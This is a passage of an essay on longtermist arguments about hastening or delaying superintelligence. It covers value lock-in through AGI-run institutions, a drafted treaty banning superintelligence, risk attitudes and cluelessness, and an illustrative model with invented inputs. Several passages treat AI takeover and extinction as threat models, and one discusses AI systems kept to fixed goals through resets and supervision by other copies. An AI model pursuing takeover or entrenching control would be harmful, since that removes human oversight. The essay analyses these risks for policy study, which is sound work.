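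Speeding up a protective technology is also easier because it does not need everyone's agreement. If 20 groups could each release something dangerous, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will release it. If 20 funders each have a 10 percent chance of backing a useful defence, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will back it. Sandberg sees this as an advantage if people can tell which technologies are protective. They can misjudge this, as the inventor Hiram Maxim did when he reportedly said that his machine gun would make war impossible.

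Mechanize itself is trying to hasten full automation, and its essay ends by inviting engineers to help. If the company can bring automation forward by a few years, it can change whether automation arrives before or after the defences against its dangers. A few years would matter to a longtermist. In the pathogen example, having detection one year sooner cuts existential risk by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 million years of delay at the exchange rate for a billion-year future.

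## Judging whether haste or delay makes a bad future permanent

The date when a powerful technology arrives can affect who controls it and what they want to do with it. In the past, the timing has usually mattered for a few generations at most, because rulers die, empires fall and people change their minds. It would matter far more to a longtermist if advanced AI let the people in charge keep their values in force for millions of years. This would be a form of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very likely to last for an extremely long time.

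*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes MacAskill comparing society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later cool and set. Both sides of the debate about pace can use this comparison, since haste might let the glass set before anyone has thought about its shape, while delay might give someone worse the chance to shape it.

### How values could last for millions of years

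In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed account of lock-in. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The institution would have to remember its goal, keep acting on it, and stop others from interfering.

Remembering the goal is the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of a file and, when they differ, restore the version most of them share. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of changing between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. An earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

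An institution could preserve its founders' goals by storing whole minds, such as AGI systems that had learned in detail what the founders wanted. Written instructions are not enough, because situations will come up that the writers never considered. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about dilemmas that modern technology has created. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares consulting the stored minds to interpreting the American constitution by summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

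A government today needs soldiers and officials to act on its goal, but they have their own aims and sometimes join a coup. AGI systems that shared the government's goal could replace them. Those systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their values. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the systems to a tested state, having copies that have learned less supervise copies that have learned more, and letting many copies vote on hard decisions. A very cautious institution could also forbid any philosophy or new technology that might raise doubts.

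Finally, the institution has to prevent interference. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no rival countries. It could also afford to watch everyone using AI. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall.

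Finnveden and colleagues argue only that this is feasible. They do not claim that anyone will do it, that it will be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that the long-run future depends heavily on choices made now. Most people might refuse to commit themselves forever, or might come to similar values after enough thought. They are most confident about storing values and defending the institution, and less confident that AI systems would keep the same goals. They are also more confident about millions of years on Earth than about trillions of years in space, because a society could stay stable on Earth by giving up growth and new technology.

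MacAskill argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He based this estimate on judgement, not calculation.

He also points out that a government would not need permanent control from the start. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, and uses those years to halve the chance for the next 20. If it keeps halving the chance for each new period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has about a 65 percent chance of staying in power indefinitely. If the chance instead stayed at 20 percent in each period, the government would have only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years.

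### Doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he says that not dying is very different from having stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, yet people keep having to change it.

These examples are weaker than they look, because no firm can regularly consult an exact copy of its founder and let the copy overrule the managers. But nobody has seen an AI system keep the same goals through centuries of learning, and Finnveden and colleagues admit they cannot rule out every source of drift.

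Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world. He thinks this would require a single AI to leap far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill thinks a small lead could become decisive if progress keeps accelerating. He adds that lock-in might happen without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely.

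Even if rival powers keep competing, the result might be fairly predictable. Hanson describes a second way for values to settle, in which competition gradually selects the ones that spread best. A longtermist might dislike that future as much as a dictatorship, since those values need not be good.

Hanson expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that such a power could rule forever, but a billion years of bad government would still be a disaster on almost any longtermist calculation.

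*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes MacAskill's claims that society is easy to shape now and that early flexibility has historically given way to rigidity. If the critic is right, history is little help in judging how likely lock-in is. The argument from AGI could still succeed, because it depends on abilities that no past ruler had.

Some lock-in is also likely eventually, because even a small yearly chance that a society enters a state it never leaves adds up over time. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of entering such a state within a thousand years is 63 percent.

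### How haste could fix the wrong values

If a European empire had been able to lock in its values in 1700, slavery might still be legal. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, and can't be sure which of their beliefs are wrong. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warns that locking in our best guesses could make such errors permanent. His book suggests a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends perhaps many centuries working out what a good future would be.

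This is a reason to delay AGI if the arrival of AGI tends to cut reflection short. Otherwise, people could build AGI first and reflect afterwards.

AGI might make a bad future permanent by making the world change very quickly. If decades of new weapons and political upheaval arrived within a year or two, leaders would want mass surveillance and loyal AI systems just to survive. Once they had these systems, they could use them to extend their rule at little extra cost.

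Fast progress also makes any given lead more valuable. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every two years, that country's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Slowing progress would therefore spread power more evenly if the lead stayed at six months. A slowdown that exempted one government's project would instead concentrate power.

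In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that, on the present path, a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps with a government. If the company managed to align it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

Those people might not be typical. MacAskill thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. A year of delay could help if legislatures used it to decide whom military AI must obey, for instance by requiring it to refuse unconstitutional orders. Without such rules, an automated army could let one person carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join.

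### How delay could fix them too

Delay can change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Someone who thinks an American-led future would be much better than a Chinese-led one would count this as a loss, even if the Chinese company were just as careful about safety. That person should also ask whether American power would stay with people who would use it well. In the February interview, MacAskill says a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor.

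Enforcing a delay may also require a powerful organisation. Hanson similarly objects to the long reflection because a central body strong enough to limit competition between countries could also lock in values. MacAskill recognises part of this problem in his book, saying that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest an institution that resists all changes except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would be hard to design, since whoever controlled the approved sources would control everything else.

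Delay could also turn into permanent stagnation. Aschenbrenner warns in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that this would leave the world exposed to today's risks, but longtermists would consider it a catastrophe even if nothing destroyed humanity. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, when it would have nearly all the important capabilities that technology could provide. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that if humanity stayed on Earth forever, only about one ten-billionth of the future lives in their main estimate would exist.

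A ban on AGI would, however, block the technology that makes lock-in so feasible. Human officials would have to enforce the ban, and they grow old, disagree and lose elections. This gives delay a substantial advantage over haste, but it doesn't rule out lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability.

### A ban with no end date

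Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence with no end date. According to the site, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prepared the draft as a starting point and does not expect governments to adopt it soon.

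The treaty would create a new international agency, which would have to supervise any group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (together worth about $500,000 in 2025). The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. As a last resort, member countries could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project anywhere, including in countries that had not joined.

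A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and others could still attack any project aimed at superintelligence. The drafters include these conditions because one departure could restart the race. They also point out that treaties of unlimited duration, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, are common.

Ending the ban from within could be hard, because a single member can block an amendment. If 190 countries had joined, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting even after superintelligence became safe to build, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 15 percent. A majority of the agency's 15-member council could loosen the technical limits without an amendment, but it could not change the treaty's basic purpose.

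Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the ban to last forever. The website answers no to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, because researchers will eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or someone will evade the ban. It adds that holding humanity at its present level would be a poor choice even if possible, and would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Their preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that future researchers have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first attempt.

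This plan answers the charge that they want stagnation, but the treaty doesn't include it. The drafters left it out because countries can agree to stop the race without agreeing on what should come afterwards. The omission makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes the treaty harder to end.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, give more specific conditions in a separate proposal that the United States and China would lead. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a record of success over many years, experts agree that the methods work, there are strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists. They expect this could take decades. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. These conditions are useful because people can check some of them, but a government that benefits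 from the ban could always find a dissenting expert to justify keeping it.

A longer ban is also harder to enforce if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given AI system by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years, too few for inspectors to notice. This is the main reason for restricting research as well as chips. If the research continued in secret, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or let the ban fail.

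Supporters of controls think people exaggerate the danger of tyranny. Scher and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, and that governments can limit an agency's powers and make its work transparent. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so inspectors would not need to watch everyone. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends chip tracking in a different plan, a proposed deal between the United States and China that critics had called a "global panopticon".

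A comparison with nuclear inspections only partly supports the defenders. Inspectors can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, whereas AI chips have so many uses that checking what they do could reveal a great deal about their users. Registering large data centres is fairly harmless, but deciding which calculations people may run gives officials much more power.

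The agency in the treaty would have difficulty becoming a permanent dictatorship. Ten of its 15 council members would serve two-year terms, its director could serve at most eight years, and it would rely on member countries for money and force. Those countries would be the greater danger, especially if a few of them used the ban to keep everyone else weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept these dangers because they think the alternative is almost certain extinction. People who think superintelligence is less dangerous should demand better safeguards against a permanent ban. Suppose the existential risk from superintelligence is 10 percent without a ban and 2 percent with one, and that a permanent ban would lose nearly all the future's value. The ban is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 8 percent. If the risk is 50 percent without a ban and 10 percent with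 one, the limit rises to about 44 percent.

### Whether waiting improves what gets locked in

We can add the quality of the future to Binder's model of when to launch superintelligence. As before, $b$ is background risk, $p$ is the launch risk and $k$ is the rate of safety progress. Let $g$ be the yearly rate at which waiting changes the expected value of the future that follows a successful launch. It is positive if the people in control are likely to be wiser or kinder each year, and negative if they are likely to be worse. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

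$$kp = (b-g)(1-p).$$

If $b$ is 0.1 percent and waiting improves the future by 0.1 percent a year, the two cancel, but if waiting makes the future worse by the same amount, the loss from waiting doubles. The table is based on an assumed starting launch risk of 20 percent and a $k$ of 10 percent.

| Yearly effect of waiting on quality | Net yearly cost of waiting | Launch once risk is below | Wait |
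|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1% | None | No limit | As long as quality keeps improving |
| +0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 37 years |
| None | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| −0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 23 years |
| −0.9% | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |

The improvement in the first row could not continue forever, because a future with half the best possible value would reach the maximum after about 700 years.

These small changes matter most when safety research is slow or nearly finished. In the table, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about 2.5 percent of its present value, which far outweighs a 0.1 percent fall in quality. If $k$ is only 0.5 percent, the first year raises that chance by about 0.125 percent, which justifies waiting if quality stays the same but not if quality falls by 0.1 percent a year.

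Nobody can measure $g$ this precisely, so people have to judge whether it is positive. The abolition of slavery is evidence that values can improve over a few centuries. But MacAskill also lists six countries where leaders have recently entrenched or extended their power, including Russia, China and Turkey. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has had much influence on values in the past, so he would expect less from a period set aside for deliberating.

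If values improve mainly because new generations replace old ones, a short delay will achieve little. At the present death rate, only about 4 percent of people alive today would die during a five-year pause. A pause that short is more likely to improve the future by changing laws and institutions than by changing most people's moral views.

By changing who leads, delay could easily alter the expected value of the future by 0.1 percent a year. Suppose the present leader would create a future worth 0.6 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, and a rival would create one worth 0.3. If each year of delay makes the rival 0.2 percentage points more likely to take the lead, the expected value falls by 0.0006, which is 0.1 percent of 0.6. If the rival would create the better future, the same change is a reason to wait. People should therefore compare the leaders they expect at the end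 of a delay, including any who might take over the leading country, rather than assume that the leader won't change.

They should also ask how the delay will end. To a longtermist, the time lost in a 20-year pause matters very little, but a 2 percent chance that the pause never ends is about as bad as 20 years of background risk at 0.1 percent a year. An expiry date would lower that chance. But if countries could extend the pause only by unanimous agreement, one country's objection could end it before superintelligence was safe.

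## Allowing for attitudes to risk and deep uncertainty

The calculations so far have ranked options by expected value. But two people who agree on how good and how likely every outcome is can still choose differently because their risk attitudes differ. A risk attitude is how much extra weight someone gives to bad outcomes, beyond their probability and size.

Suppose launching a superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of success and otherwise kills everyone, while a permanent ban would certainly leave humanity with a stagnant future. If extinction is worth 0, the stagnant future 0.7 and the future after a successful launch 1, then launching has an expected value of 0.8, which is higher than the ban's 0.7. Some people would still choose the ban, and many decision theorists think that choice can be rational.

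### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The best-developed theory that allows this choice is risk-weighted expected utility, according to Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out in 2013. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If the outcomes have values $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and $P_k$ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as $u_k$, then

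$$\text{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r(P_k)\,(u_k - u_{k-1}).$$

The function $r$ represents the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives expected value. If $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less. The launch then scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which is lower than the ban's score, still 0.7.

The same person should prefer the launch if a stagnant world under the ban has more than about a 4.4 percent chance of destroying itself. If that chance is 10 percent, for example, the ban scores only $0.9^2 \times 0.7$, or about 0.57.

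Risk aversion can favour haste even when expected value favours waiting. Suppose that waiting gives a 70 percent chance of a future worth 1 and a 30 percent chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. A hurried launch gives a 95 percent chance of survival, but a future worth only 0.65, because nobody had time to design good institutions. Waiting has the higher expected value, 0.70 against 0.62. But if we model risk aversion by squaring the probability of survival, haste scores higher, 0.59 against 0.49.

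If the only possible outcomes are extinction and one kind of good future, attitudes to risk make no difference, since everyone prefers the higher chance of survival. They also don't help determine whether a faster or slower pace gives humanity that higher chance, say 70 percent rather than 55 percent. They matter when there is a third possible outcome, such as stagnation or a future worse than extinction.

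### When terrible futures are possible

Pettigrew argues that risk aversion could lead longtermists to a conclusion almost none of them would accept. His model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance to a long happy future, in which 10 billion people at a time live superb lives for a billion years. It gives a 1 in 10 million chance to an equally long miserable future that is as bad as the happy one is good. Extinction within a century has a 1 in 100 chance, and most of the rest goes to a mediocre future.

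A donor can support a charity that makes extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000, or one that makes it more likely by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The first charity makes all the other futures proportionally more likely, which adds about a billion years of superb life in expectation.

With $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, the ranking reverses. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its weight is about 3 in 100 million, compared with 15 in 100 million for the miserable future. The donor should therefore support the charity that hastens extinction. This risk attitude isn't extreme, since a birdwatcher who had it would swap an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none for the certainty of seeing about 35.

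The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. Let $h$ be the probability of the happy future and $m$ the probability of the miserable one, and ignore the mediocre future. A person with $r(p) = p^k$ should want to prevent extinction as long as

$$h^k > m(1-m)^{k-1}.$$

The table shows how likely the miserable future has to be before such a person stops wanting to prevent extinction.

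| Chance of the happy future | Expected value ($k = 1$) | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 10 billion |

A longtermist who thinks a very good future is about as likely as not can be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive. The same risk aversion is hard to reconcile with wanting survival if they think such a future is very unlikely.

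Even then, hastening extinction is a poor response. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out that people could instead work directly against what might make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation. Other methods, such as building weapons for a great-power war, could make a miserable future more likely.

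In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew says he offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. The argument gives people who fear terrible futures a reason to delay whatever would make those futures possible on a huge scale, such as creating vast numbers of digital minds.

### Whose risk attitude should count

Someone who is not risk-averse might still have to be cautious on other people's behalf. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit, three would rather go down, and the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that the attitudes of a group's more risk-averse members deserve extra weight.

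Buchak goes further, as Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. She holds that if we don't know the risk attitudes of the people we affect, we should use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. On this view, we should use very cautious weights for decisions that mainly affect future people, since nobody knows their risk attitudes. She thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. With that weighting, and if $r$ is a power of $p$, the launch in the opening example scores about 0.56.

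Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that deferring to future people can be unworkable, because our choices affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk. For example, a turbulent technological transition might produce cautious people and a long calm pause might produce bold ones, so that either choice would lead to people who would have preferred the other.

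Mogensen thinks that respecting people's risk attitudes means judging how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own standards, then combining the judgments. This doesn't work for someone who will exist only if the gamble succeeds, since there is no outcome in which that person loses. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) rejects risk aversion altogether in choices that affect other people's welfare.

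These are good reasons not to let the supposed caution of future generations decide how fast technology should advance. All of them except Snowden's leave open whether decision-makers may be risk-averse themselves.

### When a larger future is hardly better

Longtermists would usually value a stagnant future at less than 0.7. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a ban that kept humanity on Earth would score about one ten-billionth on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, and $r$ would have to raise $p$ to a power above 100 before the ban beat the launch. So someone who prefers the ban probably also thinks that value levels off as the future gets larger.

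Greaves and MacAskill note that this is how the standard account represents risk aversion, with each extra unit of welfare adding less than the one before. One simple version is

$$u(N) = \frac{N}{N+K},$$

where $N$ is the number of future lives and $K$ is the number at which the future reaches half its maximum value. If $K$ is 43 trillion, a future of $10^{14}$ lives on Earth is worth 0.7 and a future of $10^{24}$ lives is worth almost exactly 1.

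This makes a pause more attractive. In the earlier example, where a ban would cut existential risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, the ban was worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent was below 8 percent. If permanent stagnation loses only 30 percent of the future's value, while extinction still loses all of it, that limit rises to about 27 percent. The galaxies that recede during a delay also matter even less than before.

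But if value levels off early enough, the interests of people alive today start to matter, and they can favour haste. (Bostrom's person-affecting model applied a similar curve to the length of one person's life.) Suppose that all future people together can never count for more than a fixed number of people alive now and, as before, that a one-year delay leads to 62 million deaths.

| Most that all future people can count for | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
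|---|---|
| 100 trillion lives | 0.00006 percentage points |
| 1 trillion lives | 0.006 percentage points |
| 80 billion lives | 0.07 percentage points |
| 8 billion lives | 0.4 percentage points |
| Nothing | 0.8 percentage points |

The last row is close to the trade-off that Barnett recommends. To favor a similar trade-off, a longtermist would have to believe that all later generations together matter about as much as the one alive now, which few would accept.

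### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

A person can also be averse to the risk that their own efforts will achieve nothing or do harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, quoted by 80,000 Hours, explains that this attitude counts against working to prevent extinction because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing whether humanity goes extinct early.

People with this attitude will tend to choose work with visible results, such as getting an existing vaccine to patients sooner, over attempts to change when superintelligence arrives. If they particularly dread doing harm, they may avoid both helping to build AI and campaigning for a pause, which might backfire.

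*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, understood as a desire that the world be better. It gives an example based on a coin toss, in which the numbers represent how good the world will be.

| Action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

B is better for the world, because it gives an even chance of a final value of 10 or 21, while A gives an even chance of 10 or 20. But A is certain to improve the world by 10, while B improves it by either 0 or 21. Someone who badly wants to make a difference may therefore choose A.

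When each person wants to be sure of making a difference, the group can also do worse. Suppose two people can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will work, but nobody knows which. If both people choose the risky project, they will certainly save four lives and do no harm. If both choose the safe project to be sure of making a difference, they will save the same number of lives but also do some harm.

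Longtermists are often in this position. If one funder prepares for dangerous AI and another for engineered pathogens, either may waste its money, but together they protect against both dangers. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who still prefer the safe project may do so because they want their own lives to have more meaning. That wish is understandable, but it is a poor basis for deciding how fast the world should develop a technology.

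What this attitude recommends also depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a regulator, doing nothing means letting AI development continue, while for a developer it might mean not training the next model. If both are afraid of causing harm, the regulator will hesitate to impose a pause and the developer will hesitate to end one. *Better difference-making views* explores versions of the attitude that do not give inaction special status, and finds that most of them could support risky longtermist projects even more strongly than expected value does.

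### Unknown probabilities

Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. This is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. One way to model it is to calculate an option's expected value on every probability a person considers reasonable, and then score the option as

$$\alpha \times \text{lowest} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{highest}.$$

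The person is ambiguity-averse if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

Suppose the chance of a successful launch could be anything from 50 to 95 percent. If $\alpha$, the weight on the worst case, is 0.5, the launch scores 0.725, slightly more than a guaranteed stagnant future worth 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the launch scores 0.61 and the stagnant future ranks higher.

But nobody knows how dangerous a stagnant world would be either. If its chance of survival could be anything from 40 to 95 percent, the ban scores only 0.38 with $\alpha$ at 0.75, and the launch again scores higher. Greaves and colleagues argue similarly that the danger humanity faces is already very unclear, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to prevent extinction makes it less clear. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours caution about AI only if we understand the dangers of waiting better than the dangers of AI. That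 may be true of a short pause, since the world would change less during it.

### Whether anyone can predict the long run

Barnett thinks the uncertainty is much deeper. Even with plenty of data, experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He therefore judges AI policy by its effects on people alive today, which he thinks are the only effects anyone can predict with reasonable confidence.

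Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In simple cases, we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad, so we can treat them as cancelling out. For example, going to one shop rather than another may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. In complex cases, we have substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

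Delaying AI gives safety researchers more time, but it may also help careless rivals, and we can't assume that these effects cancel out just because they are hard to compare. Someone who thinks a delay could change humanity's chance of survival by anything from −1 to +2 percentage points may have no basis for ranking haste and delay.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry about prediction by looking for states of the world that last. Most effects fade. If a policy's effect shrinks by 1 percent a year, it adds up to only about 100 years of the initial effect. Extinction does not fade, and neither would rule by an AI system that could preserve its goals. We don't need to predict anything else about the world in a million years to know that extinction would matter then.

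This is a good answer to Barnett's comparison with housing. An AI catastrophe in the 2030s would be a near-term event, even though its consequences would be long-term. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Guthmann adds that some large changes are easier to predict than details. Someone who was told five million years ago that humans would evolve might have predicted that they would come to dominate chimpanzees, but little else.

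Barnett can still rely on his argument that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it. Denkenberger, another commenter, answers that the stakes are still astronomical unless the eventual loss is certain. A 1 percent chance that preventing a takeover would keep humans in control for a billion years is worth 10 million years of human control in expectation. Denkenberger would say the same of a one-in-a-billion chance, but that chance of a billion years is worth only one year in expectation, unless later years are far more valuable than present ones.

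We can know that some effects last without knowing whether a delay makes them better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view is plausible for research meant to make AI safer, but less clearly so for changes in pace, because Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. So a longtermist might reasonably feel clueless about a moratorium but not about safety research.

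We may also be missing the most important consideration. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had no idea how much science would matter. They reply that we can include a category for possibilities nobody has thought of, and still act on our best estimates. But that category doesn't help us choose between haste and delay. Their suggestion that society could fund more research before acting is more useful here, since the results might show whether a delay would raise or lower the risk.

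Barnett's own approach has a similar weakness. Guthmann objects that nobody can claim not to know the harms of AI and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, he expects it would have little effect on the medicines people take until the early 2040s, because drugs take so long to test and approve. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggests that the amount of change, rather than the number of years, limits how far ahead we can predict. If economic growth became ten times as fast, he would expect the period we can predict to shrink from decades to years. So forecasts of AI's near-term benefits become less reliable the faster AI transforms the world.

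### Tiny chances of vast value

Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 might have a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. If $10^{24}$ people are still to come, her gift saves one life in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save about a quarter of a life. To maximise expected value, she should fund the work on extinction, although her gift will almost certainly achieve nothing.

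Many people think a theory with this result is mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their case for longtermism may depend on how we should treat very small probabilities. The size of the future raises the same problem. On their figures, even a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ people to the expected total, so that total depends largely on the most extreme scenario that someone takes seriously.

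If we ignored any probability below some limit, such as one in a million, then 10,000 donors who could each cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million would have no reason to do so, even though together they would cut it by 0.1 percentage points. Risk-weighted expected utility reduces the weight of tiny chances of very good outcomes, but not of very bad ones. With squared weights, a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful future gets a weight of one in a trillion, while the same chance of a terrible future gets a weight of two in a million.

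This objection has less force for a government deciding how fast AI should develop. If the risk is 20 percent and a delay would change it by a percentage point, the decision does not depend on tiny probabilities. It does depend on them when people expect a delay to make almost no difference. In a billion-year future, a one-in-a-billion chance that a year's delay saves humanity would make up for the lost year, and an equal chance that it dooms humanity would double the loss. Nobody can tell which is more likely, so expected value is not a useful guide at that scale.

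### What counts as playing safe

When probabilities are this uncertain, people often fall back on a default. Barnett rejects the default of being more careful as the stakes rise. He knows of no historical case in which such caution clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. He adds that caution across a whole society usually requires coercion, so he prefers a "presumption of liberty".

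The loss of freedom is real, but the lack of precedents for a technology killing everyone is weak evidence against that risk. Early factories could not have killed everyone, and if an earlier technology had, we would not be here to observe it.

It is also unclear which option is the default. Leaving AI companies alone means accepting very rapid change, while stopping AI would keep technology closer to what people know but require a large political change.

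Someone with squared weights prefers a stagnant future worth 0.7 to the launch only if stagnation carries a total risk of less than about 4.4 percent. If the only danger were natural disasters, with a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the total would take about 39,000 years to reach that level. But a stagnant world would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and if these and other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year, the total reaches 4.4 percent in 45 years. A 20-year pause would add only about 2 percent, so the same person could support a pause and oppose a permanent ban.

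## Combining the steps in one calculation

We can add two later steps to Binder's launch model: the value of an AI-run future ($v$) and the yearly effect of waiting on the future's quality ($g$). The expected value of launching after $T$ years is then

$$V(T) = e^{-(b-g)T}\,\bigl(1 - p(T)(1-v)\bigr), \qquad p(T) = p_0\,e^{-kT},$$

where 1 is the value of a good human-led future that begins today. This is an illustrative extension of Binder's model, not a published result, and the inputs below are invented to represent two points of view.

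Waiting stops being worthwhile once the expected loss from a launch, $p(1-v)$, falls below

$$\frac{b-g}{b-g+k}.$$

### Two profiles

| | Cautious | Accelerationist |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk today, $p_0$ | 20% | 5% |
| Safety progress per year, $k$ | 10% | 1% |
| Background risk per year, $b$ | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Yearly effect of waiting on quality, $g$ | None | −0.2% |
| Value of an AI-run future, $v$ | 0 | 0.5 |
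| Expected loss from launching now, $p_0(1-v)$ | 20% | 2.5% |
| Net yearly cost of waiting, $b-g$ | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Launch once the expected loss is below | 1.0% | 33% |
| Best wait | 30 years | None |
| Expected value of launching now | 0.800 | 0.975 |
| Expected value of launching in 30 years | 0.961 | 0.845 |

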